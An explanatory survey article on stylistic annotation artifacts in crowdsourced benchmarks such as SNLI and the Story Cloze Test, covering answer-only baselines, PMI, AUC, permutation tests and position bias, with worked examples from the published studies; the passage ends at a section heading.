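# Stylistic artifacts in human-written benchmark answers: how writing habits reveal labels, and what debiasing has achieved

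## What is a stylistic artifact in a benchmark?

A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare language models. To build large ones, researchers have often hired crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, to write both the correct and the incorrect answers. The two kinds of answer tend to differ in style. One may be longer, contain more negations, or end more often in an exclamation mark. A stylistic artifact is a difference of this kind, and it lets a program pick the right answer without the reasoning the benchmark is meant to test.

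One item from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, shows how this looks up close. A crowdworker read the sentence "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker then had to write three sentences of their own:

| The task | What the worker wrote |
|---|---|
| Something definitely true | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
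| Something that might be true | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
| Something definitely false | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses this item to point out three habits. For the true sentence, the worker removed detail by changing the woman and the two men to "people" and the exact count to "at least three". For the sentence that might be true, the worker kept the scene and added a purpose, "to help provide for her family", which the original neither confirms nor rules out. For the false sentence, the worker added a "not".

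All three sentences follow the worker's instructions. But a reader who couldn't see the original sentence could still make a decent guess at each one's label, and the same writing habits recur across SNLI often enough for a program to use them to predict labels.

### Two formats

SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging what one sentence, the premise, implies about the truth of another, the hypothesis. Each pair of sentences has one of three labels: entailment (given the premise, the hypothesis must be true), contradiction (it must be false) or neutral (it could be either). Some other NLI datasets have only two labels, entailed and not entailed. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) describe premise, hypothesis and label as the structure that NLI datasets generally share, whatever their size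 or genre.

The second format is multiple choice. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) takes its terms for this format from educational testing. An item has a stem, which is the question, and a set of choices. One choice is the best answer and the others are distractors. The labels in this format are "right" and "wrong".

In both formats, a score means little without the chance level, which is the score that guessing would earn. With equally common options, the chance level is 50% for two options, 33% for three and 25% for four. It is higher when some labels are more common than others, because a guesser can always pick the most common one. For example, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SNLI, merged the neutral and contradiction labels into "not entailed". A program that always answered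 "not entailed" would then have been right about 66% of the time, rather than 50%.

### How crowdworkers write the answers

For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The premises were captions that earlier workers had written for photographs on Flickr. The new workers saw each caption without its photograph and were asked to write one alternative caption that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples they were given were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", respectively. Workers could write as briefly as they liked. A page of frequently asked questions listed a few tricks to avoid, such as reusing one sentence for many different captions.

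An SNLI worker was given a label and then wrote a sentence to fit it, whereas normally a sentence exists first and a reader judges whether it is true. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that when a writer has the label in mind, the text can be regarded as an effect of the label. Any habit a person has when told to write something false can then end up in the examples labeled false and nowhere else.

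Poliak and colleagues call datasets of this kind "elicited". They distinguish them from "judged" datasets, in which people only label pairs that a program put together, and "recast" datasets, which researchers convert automatically from data made for another task. MultiNLI, which extends the SNLI method to premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres, is also an elicited dataset.

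Bowman and colleagues checked the workers' output by sending about a tenth of the pairs (56,951) to four more workers each, who read the premise and hypothesis together and chose a label. With the original writer's label, each pair had five votes, and any label with at least three became the official one. The official label matched the writer's for 91% of these pairs. This was a sensible way to check the labels, but it could not have revealed that the contradictions were full of negations, because no checker had any reason to look at the hypotheses as a group.

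The Story Cloze Test is the multiple-choice counterpart. For *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) collected some 50,000 five-sentence stories from crowdworkers. They took 13,500 of these, cut the last sentence from each, and gave the remaining four to another worker, who wrote a "right ending" and a "wrong ending" for about ten cents. Each ending had to involve at least one character from the story and be realistic and sensible when read alone. In one story, Jim gets a credit card in college, runs up a debt of $10,000 and realises that he has been foolish. He devises a repayment plan in the right ending and opens another credit card in the wrong one.

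The designers included the rule about realism to keep the ending itself from revealing the answer. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* that the same person also wrote both endings, so differences between writers could not reveal it either. Three workers then rated whether each completed story made sense, and an item was kept only if all three fully accepted the version with the right ending and none fully accepted the other. That left 3,742 of 13,500 items. But Schwartz and colleagues also observe that the raters judged whole stories. Nobody asked them whether an ending, on its own, read like something a person had written to be wrong.

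### Artifacts and cues

Gururangan and colleagues conjectured that the framing of the task shapes the language workers choose, and they called the resulting patterns "annotation artifacts." An annotation artifact is a regularity in the text that comes from how the data was collected and makes the label predictable without the reasoning the benchmark is meant to test. Researchers still use the term, including for multiple-choice tests. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) applies it to superficial patterns that let models score well on such tests.

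A surface cue is a single feature of an answer's form that is more common under one label than under another. Length, a negation or an exclamation mark can each be a cue. The "not" in the bamboo item is a cue, and the artifact is the broader pattern of SNLI workers using such words much more often when they had to write something false.

Stylistic artifacts are those found in the manner of writing. Schwartz and colleagues define style as the characteristics of writing that do not depend on content, such as the number of words in a sentence. The line between style and content is not sharp, and the literature on artifacts has never strictly separated them. Swapping "woman" for "person", for example, changes both what a sentence says and how it sounds.

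### Two things that look like artifacts

A wrongly labelled item is a different problem from a stylistic artifact, because the error affects only that item and an editor can correct or delete it. Benchmarks contain many such errors, and researchers look for them separately. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators manually checked part of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, traced items to their original source where they could, and recorded the type of each error.

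An artifact is a property of the whole sample rather than of any single item. The three bamboo sentences have the right labels, and an editor who read them one by one would find nothing to fix. Gururangan and colleagues state that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect; the problem is that the sample leans towards certain kinds of entailment, contradiction and neutral sentences.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a small model of how a set of perfectly good items can lean like this. Suppose there are two labels, and a certain word goes with each of them equally often in the language at large. A person drawing up a dataset considers candidate items one at a time. Whenever the word turns up with the label that feels wrong for it, the person discards the candidate with probability *r* and draws again. All of the candidates with the "natural"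 label survive, but only a share 1 − *r* of the others do. Among the items that contain the word, the natural label therefore has a share of

1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

With no bias, the share is one half. If the person discards half of the odd-sounding candidates, it rises to two thirds, and it approaches 1 as *r* approaches 1. Every item in the dataset is still correct. Collecting more items in the same way does not change the share, because it depends only on *r*. Gardner and colleagues offer this as a rough model of the outcome, not of how workers think.

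A cue that belongs to the task can also resemble an artifact. The standard example is *TruthfulQA*, for which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, along with true and false reference answers. The questions include whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack and what happens if you smash a mirror. The true reply to a myth is very often a denial, so negations will be common among the true answers even if the writers have no verbal habits. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, concede this but argue that the form of the answers in a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much.

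Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define the distinction precisely with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it, and has a different label, would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, because swapping it for another name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. A negation in NLI is often necessary but seldom sufficient. Without the "not", the third bamboo sentence says that the woman is taking money for her sticks, which the premise would lead anyone to expect, so a reader who ignored the word would get the item wrong.

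The same word can be both an artifact and a legitimate part of the evidence. Joshi and colleagues make this point about negation in NLI data, which is linked to contradiction both by its meaning and by workers' tendency to negate the premise when they need a false sentence.

Researchers disagree about which correlations count as artifacts. Gardner and colleagues argue that in a real test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label. If there are two labels, each should have a probability of exactly one half given any one word. Even "amazing" should not predict the label of a film review, since a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Eisenstein replies that this treats different kinds of correlation as the same. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict praise in a set of restaurant reviews, but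 "pizza" does so only because these reviewers happen to like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the verdict unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Almost every word will correlate with some label in almost any dataset, so picking out the harmful correlations requires some knowledge of the task as well as counting.

Eisenstein seems right about where a correlation comes from, but the strict view still holds on the narrower question of what a test result proves. A program that answers "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "not" has not compared two sentences, whether the correlation came from English or from tired workers.

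### What a score is evidence of

This concern is generally called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question, an idea that goes back to psychological testing. Mostafazadeh and colleagues made such a claim when they wrote that any model that did well on the Story Cloze Test would be showing some deeper level of story understanding. The inference holds only if understanding the story is the only way to do well, and Schwartz and colleagues later found that a model could also do well by using the style of the endings.

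Suppose that a difference in length gives away the answer to 40 of every 100 items in a two-option test. A program that uses the difference on those items and guesses on the other 60 will score about 70%, compared with 50% by chance, without reading any of the questions. A program that read every question and understood some of them could get the same score. Namjoo and colleagues stress that this failure cannot be detected from ordinary accuracy and is found only when someone examines the answers without the questions. They also worry that developers who train a model on such data may raise its score and believe they have improved its abilities.

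### Who writes the answers

Crowdworkers are only one source of answers. Balepur and colleagues sort twelve well-known multiple-choice benchmarks by how they came about:

| Source of the items | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, QASC, Social IQA |
| Examiners, for students | AQuA, ARC, MMLU, SAT |
| The benchmark's authors | TruthfulQA |
| Language models | HellaSwag |
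| Experts together with models | SuperGPQA |

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about a third drew on a single source. New items written by hand appeared in 43% of the benchmarks, and items generated by a language model appeared in 31%. Sometimes the right and wrong answers to the same question have different writers. MedHallu, a test for medical falsehoods that Namjoo and colleagues examined, pairs a reference conclusion from an existing dataset with a false answer written by a model.

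Examiners have reason to hide the right answer from students looking for hints, while crowdworkers paid ten cents an item have reason to finish quickly. A cue found in only one group's answers suggests that the group's working conditions produced it, while a cue found in every group's answers more likely comes from the task of writing wrong answers. The discussion of each benchmark below therefore includes who wrote its answers.

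## How can one test whether answers reveal their labels?

To find artifacts, researchers hide the question from a program and check how often it still picks the right answer. This is an answer-only test. Papers on inference data usually call it a "hypothesis-only" baseline, and papers on multiple choice call it "choices-only". Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, use the more general name in their title. The test goes as follows:

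1. Remove the question, story or premise from every item.
2. Turn each remaining answer into features, which are numbers that a classifier can use, such as how many words the answer has or how often "not" occurs in it.
3. Train a new classifier on one part of the data to predict the label from these features.
4. Let it predict the labels of the rest, which it has never seen.
5. Compare its accuracy with the chance level.

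The test requires a new classifier trained on the answers alone. A model trained on complete items and then tested without the questions might do badly only because the input differs from its training data.

The classifier's accuracy is easy to misread unless it is compared with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten NLI datasets. On Add-one RTE, their classifier labelled 85.3% of the hypotheses correctly, but this baseline was also 85.3%, so the score gives no evidence that the hypotheses reveal their labels. On SNLI, the classifier scored only 69.0%, but the baseline was 34.3%, so the hypotheses revealed a great deal about their labels. The classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets.

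Many benchmarks have only a test set, but a researcher can still train a classifier on it by using cross-validation. The researcher divides the items into, say, five groups called folds, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every fold has been scored. Each item's prediction then comes from a classifier that did not train on it. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend that designers do this before they release a benchmark. They work with questions about images and hide the image rather than the question, but the procedure is the same.

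### From a length rule to a language model

The simplest classifier is a threshold on a single number, such as "label every answer longer than six words false". That rule would do very well on HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot false answers. Its correct answers average 2.3 words, and the false ones, which a language model wrote, average 11.2. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six simple features of these answers, and it was 94% accurate. Without the three features that capture length and word variety, its accuracy fell to 54%.

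Length reveals much less about the correct answer in some examinations. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied 11,990 four-option questions from the official question bank for candidate judges in Ukraine. Picking the option with the most words scores 30.1%, and picking the longest option scores 27.8%, compared with 25% by chance.

Logistic regression can combine thousands of features. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and converts the sum *s* into a probability:

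p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Schwartz and colleagues used this method on the Story Cloze endings, which crowdworkers wrote. Their classifier's features were the number of words, sequences of one to five words, and sequences of four characters. In the word sequences, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their parts of speech so that the classifier would learn style more than subject matter. The classifier was 61.2% accurate with word sequences alone, 63.9% with character sequences alone, and 64.5% with all the features, compared with 50% by chance.

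In that experiment, the classifier labeled each ending separately. Schwartz and colleagues then used the fact that exactly one of a story's two endings is right. When the classifier gave both endings the same label, they reversed the label with lower confidence. Accuracy rose to 72.4% without further training. Choosing within a pair is easier because the right ending only has to score higher than the wrong one, not pass a fixed threshold. Two answer-only scores are therefore comparable only if both classifiers labeled answers separately or both chose between them.

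fastText is an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It can notice "is not" but knows nothing of how a sentence fits together. Gururangan and colleagues trained it on SNLI hypotheses and got 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. Logistic regression and a small neural network gave similar results.

A fine-tuned language model is a stronger choice. It has already learned a lot about language from other text, and the researcher trains it further on the answers alone. Feng and colleagues did this with BERT, a 2018 language model, and reached 70.1% on SNLI hypotheses. That is only about three points more than fastText, so simple word counts were enough to find most of what BERT could. The gain can be larger, as an example below shows.

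The last option is to prompt a model without training it. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models 5 to 25 solved examples, then asked them to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. The examples also left out the questions. The tests came from ARC and MMLU, which are collections of exam questions, and HellaSwag, where people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag.

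Balepur and colleagues also had the models judge each option by itself. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, which suggests that they were comparing the options. If three options are odd numbers and one is even, for example, the even one stands out only when all four are seen together. A classifier that scores answers one at a time will miss such cues.

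The wording of the prompt seems to matter only moderately. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared two prompts on six models and found that accuracy differed by about two points at most when the models answered directly, and by up to five when they reasoned first. *BenchMarker*, the more recent toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, prompts the model to use any strategy, explain its choice, and then guess the missing question. A second prompt checks whether that guess matches the original, because a model that has reconstructed the question is not relying on style alone.

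A trained classifier learns the regularities of one dataset, while a prompted model mostly draws on what it already knows, so the two tests can give very different results. Brown and colleagues tested a text-only model on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms that a program generated from templates. The model scored 24.7 before training on the other folds and 42.7 after, so a prompted test alone would have missed most of the problem. On MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images, training changed almost nothing (34.2 before, 33.6 after). Yet GPT-4o, with no training on MMMU's folds, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images. For artifacts of writing style, training is the more direct test, because the model need not know in advance how a particular group of workers writes.

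### How much one word gives away

A classifier's accuracy shows that a leak exists but not where it is. To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. A PMI of zero means no association, and a positive value means they occur together more often than expected by chance.

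Suppose that a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and that "nobody" occurs in 40 contradictions and 5 other hypotheses. Then

PMI = ln [ (40/3,000) / ( (45/3,000) × (1/3) ) ] = ln(2.67) ≈ 0.98.

With three equally common labels, the highest possible value is ln(3), or about 1.10, so "nobody" is close to a perfect sign of contradiction. A program that answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears will be right 40 times out of 45, or 89% of the time.

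But the word occurs in only 1.5% of the hypotheses. A program that relies on the word when it appears and guesses otherwise will get 40 + 2,955/3 = 1,025 right out of 3,000, which raises its accuracy from 33.3% to about 34.2%. To reach fastText's 67% on SNLI, it would need about forty such words, no two of them in the same hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the words most strongly associated with a label are not very frequent in their data. A strong leak therefore usually combines many weak cues, and deleting the few most conspicuous words from a dataset is unlikely to fix it.

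PMI overrates rare words, since a word that occurs only once has the highest possible PMI with its label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to each raw count, which favours words that are both frequent and strongly associated with one label. For "nobody", the counts become 140 for contradiction and 205 for the other two labels together, and the PMI falls to about 0.20. A word ten times as common with the same split between labels would still have a PMI of about 0.69.

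*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) separates these two qualities. It examines a test in which each item has a claim, a reason for it, and two warrants written by crowdworkers. A warrant is an assumption that would link the reason to a conclusion, and only one of the two supports the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

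For any cue, such as the word "not", Niven and Kao define three quantities:

- Applicability is the number of items in which the cue occurs in one warrant but not in the other.
- Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the right one.
- Coverage is applicability divided by the total number of items.

A cue is worth using if its productivity is higher than chance. If a program follows the cue wherever it applies and guesses elsewhere, its expected accuracy is

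coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × chance.

In the toy example, "nobody" has a productivity of 0.89 and a coverage of 0.015. In the warrant data, "not" has a lower productivity, 0.61, but a much higher coverage, 0.64. By the formula, "not" raises accuracy from 50% to about 57%, a far larger gain than "nobody" gives, although each prediction based on it is much less reliable.

Even so, "not" explains only a little of the leak in this dataset. Its productivity in the test portion is 0.52, so using it as a cue adds less than two points of accuracy. BERT, trained on the warrants alone, averaged 65.6% on the test portion over 20 runs, with a best run of 71.2%. With the claim and reason included, its best run was 77.0%. A much simpler model that only combined word meanings averaged 56.7% on the warrants alone. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied less on "not" than the simpler models did,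 so it had evidently picked up subtler combinations of cues. A researcher who tried only a simple classifier would have badly underestimated the leak here, though not in SNLI.

### Why accuracy can mislead

A classifier's accuracy depends on how common each label is and on the score cutoff for labeling an answer right. Many researchers therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the two groups, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

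Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions written by crowdworkers, shows why the choice of measure matters. The six-feature classifier of Namjoo and colleagues labelled 75.0% of the answer options correctly, which is no better than calling every option wrong, since three quarters of them are. Its AUC was 0.542, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance, so the six features reveal little about the labels.

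### Ruling out false alarms

An answer-only test can indicate a leak where there is none, or exaggerate a real one, for example when the training and test data overlap. The right and wrong answers to a question share names and subject matter, so a classifier trained on one and tested on the other may respond to this shared content rather than to style. Namjoo and colleagues keep both answers of a pair in the same fold. When Brown and colleagues assigned VSI-Bench questions to folds at random, a classifier with hand-made features scored 43.0. When they kept all questions about the same room together, it scored 38.8. Giving the most frequent answer to each type of question scores 34.0, so nearly half of the classifier's apparent advantage came from overlap.

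A high score can also arise by chance, and a permutation test estimates how high a score chance alone could produce. The researcher swaps the labels "right" and "wrong" in randomly chosen pairs, which removes any real link between style and label, then repeats the original test. This is done thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one. For TruthfulQA, shuffled labels gave an average AUC of 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, far below the real AUC of 0.715.

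The spread depends heavily on the size of the dataset. RTE, an older NLI test, had only 277 hypotheses in this audit and a standard deviation of 0.046, so an AUC of 0.55 would mean very little. PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, had 3,676 answers in the audit and a standard deviation of 0.005. Its AUC of 0.509 passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.021), but the classifier was right only 50.2% of the time, so the leak is too small to matter.

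Results from prompted models need a further correction, because many of these models choose one position in the list of options more often than the others. If the right answer is often in that position, the model will beat chance without using the text. Ovcharov calculates the accuracy that this habit alone would produce. For each position, he multiplies the share of the model's answers that fall there by the share of right answers there, then adds up the results.

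Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, is an extreme case. On the 8,128 exam questions that Ovcharov kept after a filtering step, it answers A 92% of the time without the question, and the right answer is A in 29.0% of the items:

| Position | Share of the model's answers | Share of right answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.290 | 0.267 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.245 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.241 | 0.017 |
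| D | 0.01 | 0.223 | 0.002 |

The products add up to about 0.286, or 0.287 with unrounded shares. The model's actual score of 0.292 is well above the chance level of 0.25, which looks like a leak, but it is only 0.005 above the corrected baseline of 0.287.

Ovcharov also uses a cleaner method, presenting each item four times with the right answer in a different position each time. If a model's choices don't depend on the content, its accuracy with the right answer at A is how often it picks A, and likewise for the other positions. Those four rates add up to 1, so their average is 0.25 even if the model favors one position. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.122 with the right answer at A and 0.650 with it at D, which shows a strong bias toward the last option. But its average across the four positions was 0.357, so its choices also depended on the text. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 0.271, which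 is within the margin of error of chance.

A model may also have memorized the benchmark's answers during training. Balepur and colleagues checked for this by giving models each question with four identical options, four blank options, or no options. Only a model that has memorized the correct letter can do well on such items. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. The check would miss a model trained on the same items with the options in another order.

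### What a low score leaves open

A high score shows that the answers carry information about their labels, but not whether this makes the benchmark a bad one. A low score is less conclusive because the classifier may have been too weak or had the wrong features, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge of their own six. Brown and colleagues likewise treat their scores as lower bounds. Even a stronger classifier would miss some artifacts, because they do not exist in the answers alone.

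Feng and colleagues proved this by building two such datasets. For the first, they made three copies of every SNLI item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label, so the premise of every entailment was the word "Entailment". Each hypothesis occurs once with every label, so no hypothesis-only classifier can beat 33%. But a model that sees the premise can get every item right by reading one word.

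Someone who also tested the premises alone would discover this trick. The second dataset defeats that test as well. Feng and colleagues put one code letter into the premise and another into the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
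| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so knowing only that the premise has an A, or only that the hypothesis has a B, leaves all three labels equally likely. If the dataset consists only of these nine combinations, both partial tests score at chance, but a model that sees both letters can label every example correctly without understanding the text.

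No crowdworker would produce such a code, but Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in SNLI. When they gave BERT the last noun of the premise along with the hypothesis, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one item, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model guessed entailment, while the model with the added noun correctly answered contradiction. A camera doesn't rule out crying, but people in SNLI's photo captions often smile at the camera, and workers who had to contradict a smile often wrote that the person was crying.

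## How does writing change when people are asked for a wrong ending?

The same crowdworker wrote both endings of each Story Cloze item, so a classifier that separates right endings from wrong ones cannot be relying only on differences between writers. Schwartz and colleagues therefore used the test to find out whether the same person writes differently when the task changes.

The study compared three kinds of ending: right, wrong and original. Crowdworkers wrote the original endings as the last sentence of their own five-sentence stories. In one story, John likes a girl at work and acts silly to get her attention. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him.

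| Writer and task | Ending |
|---|---|
| The story's author, finishing the story | She feels flattered and asks John on a date. |
| A second worker, writing a right ending | The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance. |
| The same second worker, writing a wrong ending | John was happy about being rejected. |

The corpus released for training excludes the stories used in the test, so the original endings in the comparison come from different stories than the right and wrong endings.

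### The designers' precautions

Mostafazadeh and colleagues took more care than most. Before anyone could write endings, they had to pass a test in which they judged whether sample endings followed the rules. In all, 282 workers wrote the 13,500 pairs, about 48 each on average, though the busiest wrote 1,461. The designers then ran nine simple methods on the finished items to check that shallow techniques would fail:

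| Method | Accuracy on the test half |
|---|---|
| Always choose the first ending (for comparison) | 51.3% |
| More search-engine hits for the ending's main event | 52.0% |
| More words in common with the story | 49.4% |
| Word meanings closer to the story's | 53.9% |
| Mood closer to the whole story's | 49.2% |
| Mood closer to the last sentence's | 52.2% |
| Sentence meaning closer to the story's | 55.2% |
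| Typical chains of events, learned from news | 47.8% |
| Typical chains of events, learned from the stories | 49.4% |
| Neural network trained to match stories with their endings | 58.5% |

People scored 100%. Only the neural network did noticeably better than guessing, and the designers concluded that the test required a richer understanding of stories.

The test's designers had considered that an ending might give itself away. They wrote that ideally nobody should be able to answer an item without the story, and the search-engine method was a check on this. It would rank "He was cheerful after he won" above "He was mad after he won" because the first event is more common. But this only tests which event is likelier in the world, and the workers had instructions to make both endings realistic. None of the nine methods learned from endings labelled right and wrong, because the training corpus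 contained only coherent stories and the designers used the labelled validation half of the test just to adjust settings. Schwartz and colleagues trained their classifier on that half, which is how they found differences in writing style that the nine methods had not detected.

### How the endings differ

Original endings average 11 words, right endings 8.75 and wrong endings 8.47, so right and wrong endings differ by only about a quarter of a word. *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018), which two of the test's designers co-wrote, found nearly the same averages (8.71 and 8.47). A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 samples, but it didn't help to pick the right ending. A classifier that used length, a mood score and a measure of grammatical complexity was right 50.3% of the time, and guessing would be right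 half the time.

Schwartz and colleagues found more pronouns in original and right endings than in wrong ones. The word "and" is most common in original endings and least common in wrong ones. Original and right endings also have more exclamation marks, while wrong endings have more negative words such as "hates". Sharma and colleagues found more negation in wrong endings too. One of the two sentiment programs they tried rated wrong endings as less positive, and the other showed no difference. The word "pizza" is also common in wrong endings. They suggest that workers sometimes replaced an object in the right ending with the first everyday thing that came to mind.

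To see which features mattered most to their classifier, Schwartz and colleagues ranked them by weight. They left out any feature found in fewer than 5% of the training endings, since logistic regression can give a rare feature a large weight. These were the top five on each side:

| Signs of a right ending | Signs of a wrong ending |
|---|---|
| Closes on a word in "-ed" | Opens with a proper noun |
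| Contains "and" | Closes on a common noun |
| Contains an adjective | Closes on two common nouns in a row |
| Contains "to" and a verb | Contains an "-ing" form of a verb |
| Contains the letters "d th", as in "liked the" | Opens with a proper noun and a past-tense verb |

*Story Cloze Task* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017), a shorter paper on the same classifier, includes an item that fits the pattern well. In the story, Kathy finds a great pair of shoes for $300 and buys them. The right ending is "She felt buyer's remorse after the purchase", and the wrong one is "Kathy hated buying shoes". The wrong ending starts with a name, expresses dislike, uses an "-ing" form and ends with a common noun.

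Other items reverse this pattern. When Tom gets down on one knee at a carnival, the right ending opens with a name ("Tom asked Sheryl to marry him") and the wrong one doesn't ("He wiped mud off of his boot"). More than half of the endings open with a proper noun, so this cue can shift the odds only a little. The version of the classifier that Schwartz and colleagues entered in a competition combined 7,651 features.

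### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a classifier labelled single endings as right or wrong with 64.5% accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier to separate original endings from right ones, and original endings from wrong ones. Original endings are far more numerous, so the team drew five random samples, each the same size as the other group, and averaged the results. Chance accuracy is 50% in all of these experiments.

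| Comparison | Same people wrote both kinds? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong | Yes | 64.5% |
| Original and right | No | 68.5% |
| Original and wrong | No | 75.6% |

The three kinds of ending seem to lie roughly along a line, from original to right to wrong. Opening with a proper noun and closing on a common noun distinguish wrong endings from right ones, and also right endings from original ones. This helps explain why original and wrong endings are the easiest to tell apart. The strongest sign of an original ending is its length, and the second strongest is an exclamation mark. Schwartz and colleagues take the exclamation marks to mean that people show more enthusiasm when they finish their own story than someone else's.

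That reading is less secure than the result of the first experiment, because more than the task changed. Only the comparison between right and wrong endings used the same writers for both. The people who wrote the original stories earned 26 cents on average for five sentences, while those who wrote the new endings earned about ten cents for two. The new endings also had to include a character from the story, which may be one reason so many open with a name.

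The designers randomly split the items into validation and test halves, so many of the same people must have written endings in both. Before filtering, one worker had written about 11% of all the pairs. The classifier could have learned how a few prolific workers write wrong endings, and the experiment does not show how well it would do on endings by new writers.

### Choosing between two endings

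Most of the classifier's gain from 64.5% on single endings to 72.4% on pairs is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that its scores for right endings and for wrong endings form two bell curves of equal width, with their means *d* standard deviations apart. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its mean. Then

accuracy on single endings = Φ(*d* / 2)

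accuracy on pairs = Φ(*d* / √2)

The first formula gives 64.5% when *d* is about 0.74, and the second then gives 70%. The remaining two points may come from comparing endings to the same story. Those endings share a writer and a subject, and anything that raises or lowers both scores equally doesn't affect which ending is chosen.

Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017), in *Pay Attention to the Ending*, got almost the same result, 72.5%, with a neural network trained on the endings alone, without hand-designed features. Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, report that Cai and colleagues also gave the task to one person, who picked the right ending 78% of the time without seeing the story. The endings therefore contain clues that the classifiers missed. Some of the clues a person notices are probably in the content rather than the style, such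 as which of two events is the more ordinary way for a story to end.

Srinivasan and colleagues reached 72.6% accuracy with another neural network that received only the endings, each as a list of 4,800 numbers representing its meaning. When they trained it with random sentences from other stories instead of the wrong endings that workers had written, its accuracy, still without the stories, was 60.8%. Training on the workers' wrong endings therefore raised accuracy by about 12 points.

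Some of this may reflect subject matter rather than style, because a network that receives the meaning of a sentence can use both. Schwartz and colleagues masked the content words in their word sequences, but their four-character sequences still included some content. The clearest evidence for style comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose classifier reached 71.5% with all its features and 68.7% with only part-of-speech sequences, which give the order of nouns, verbs and other word types without the words themselves.

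### Adding the story

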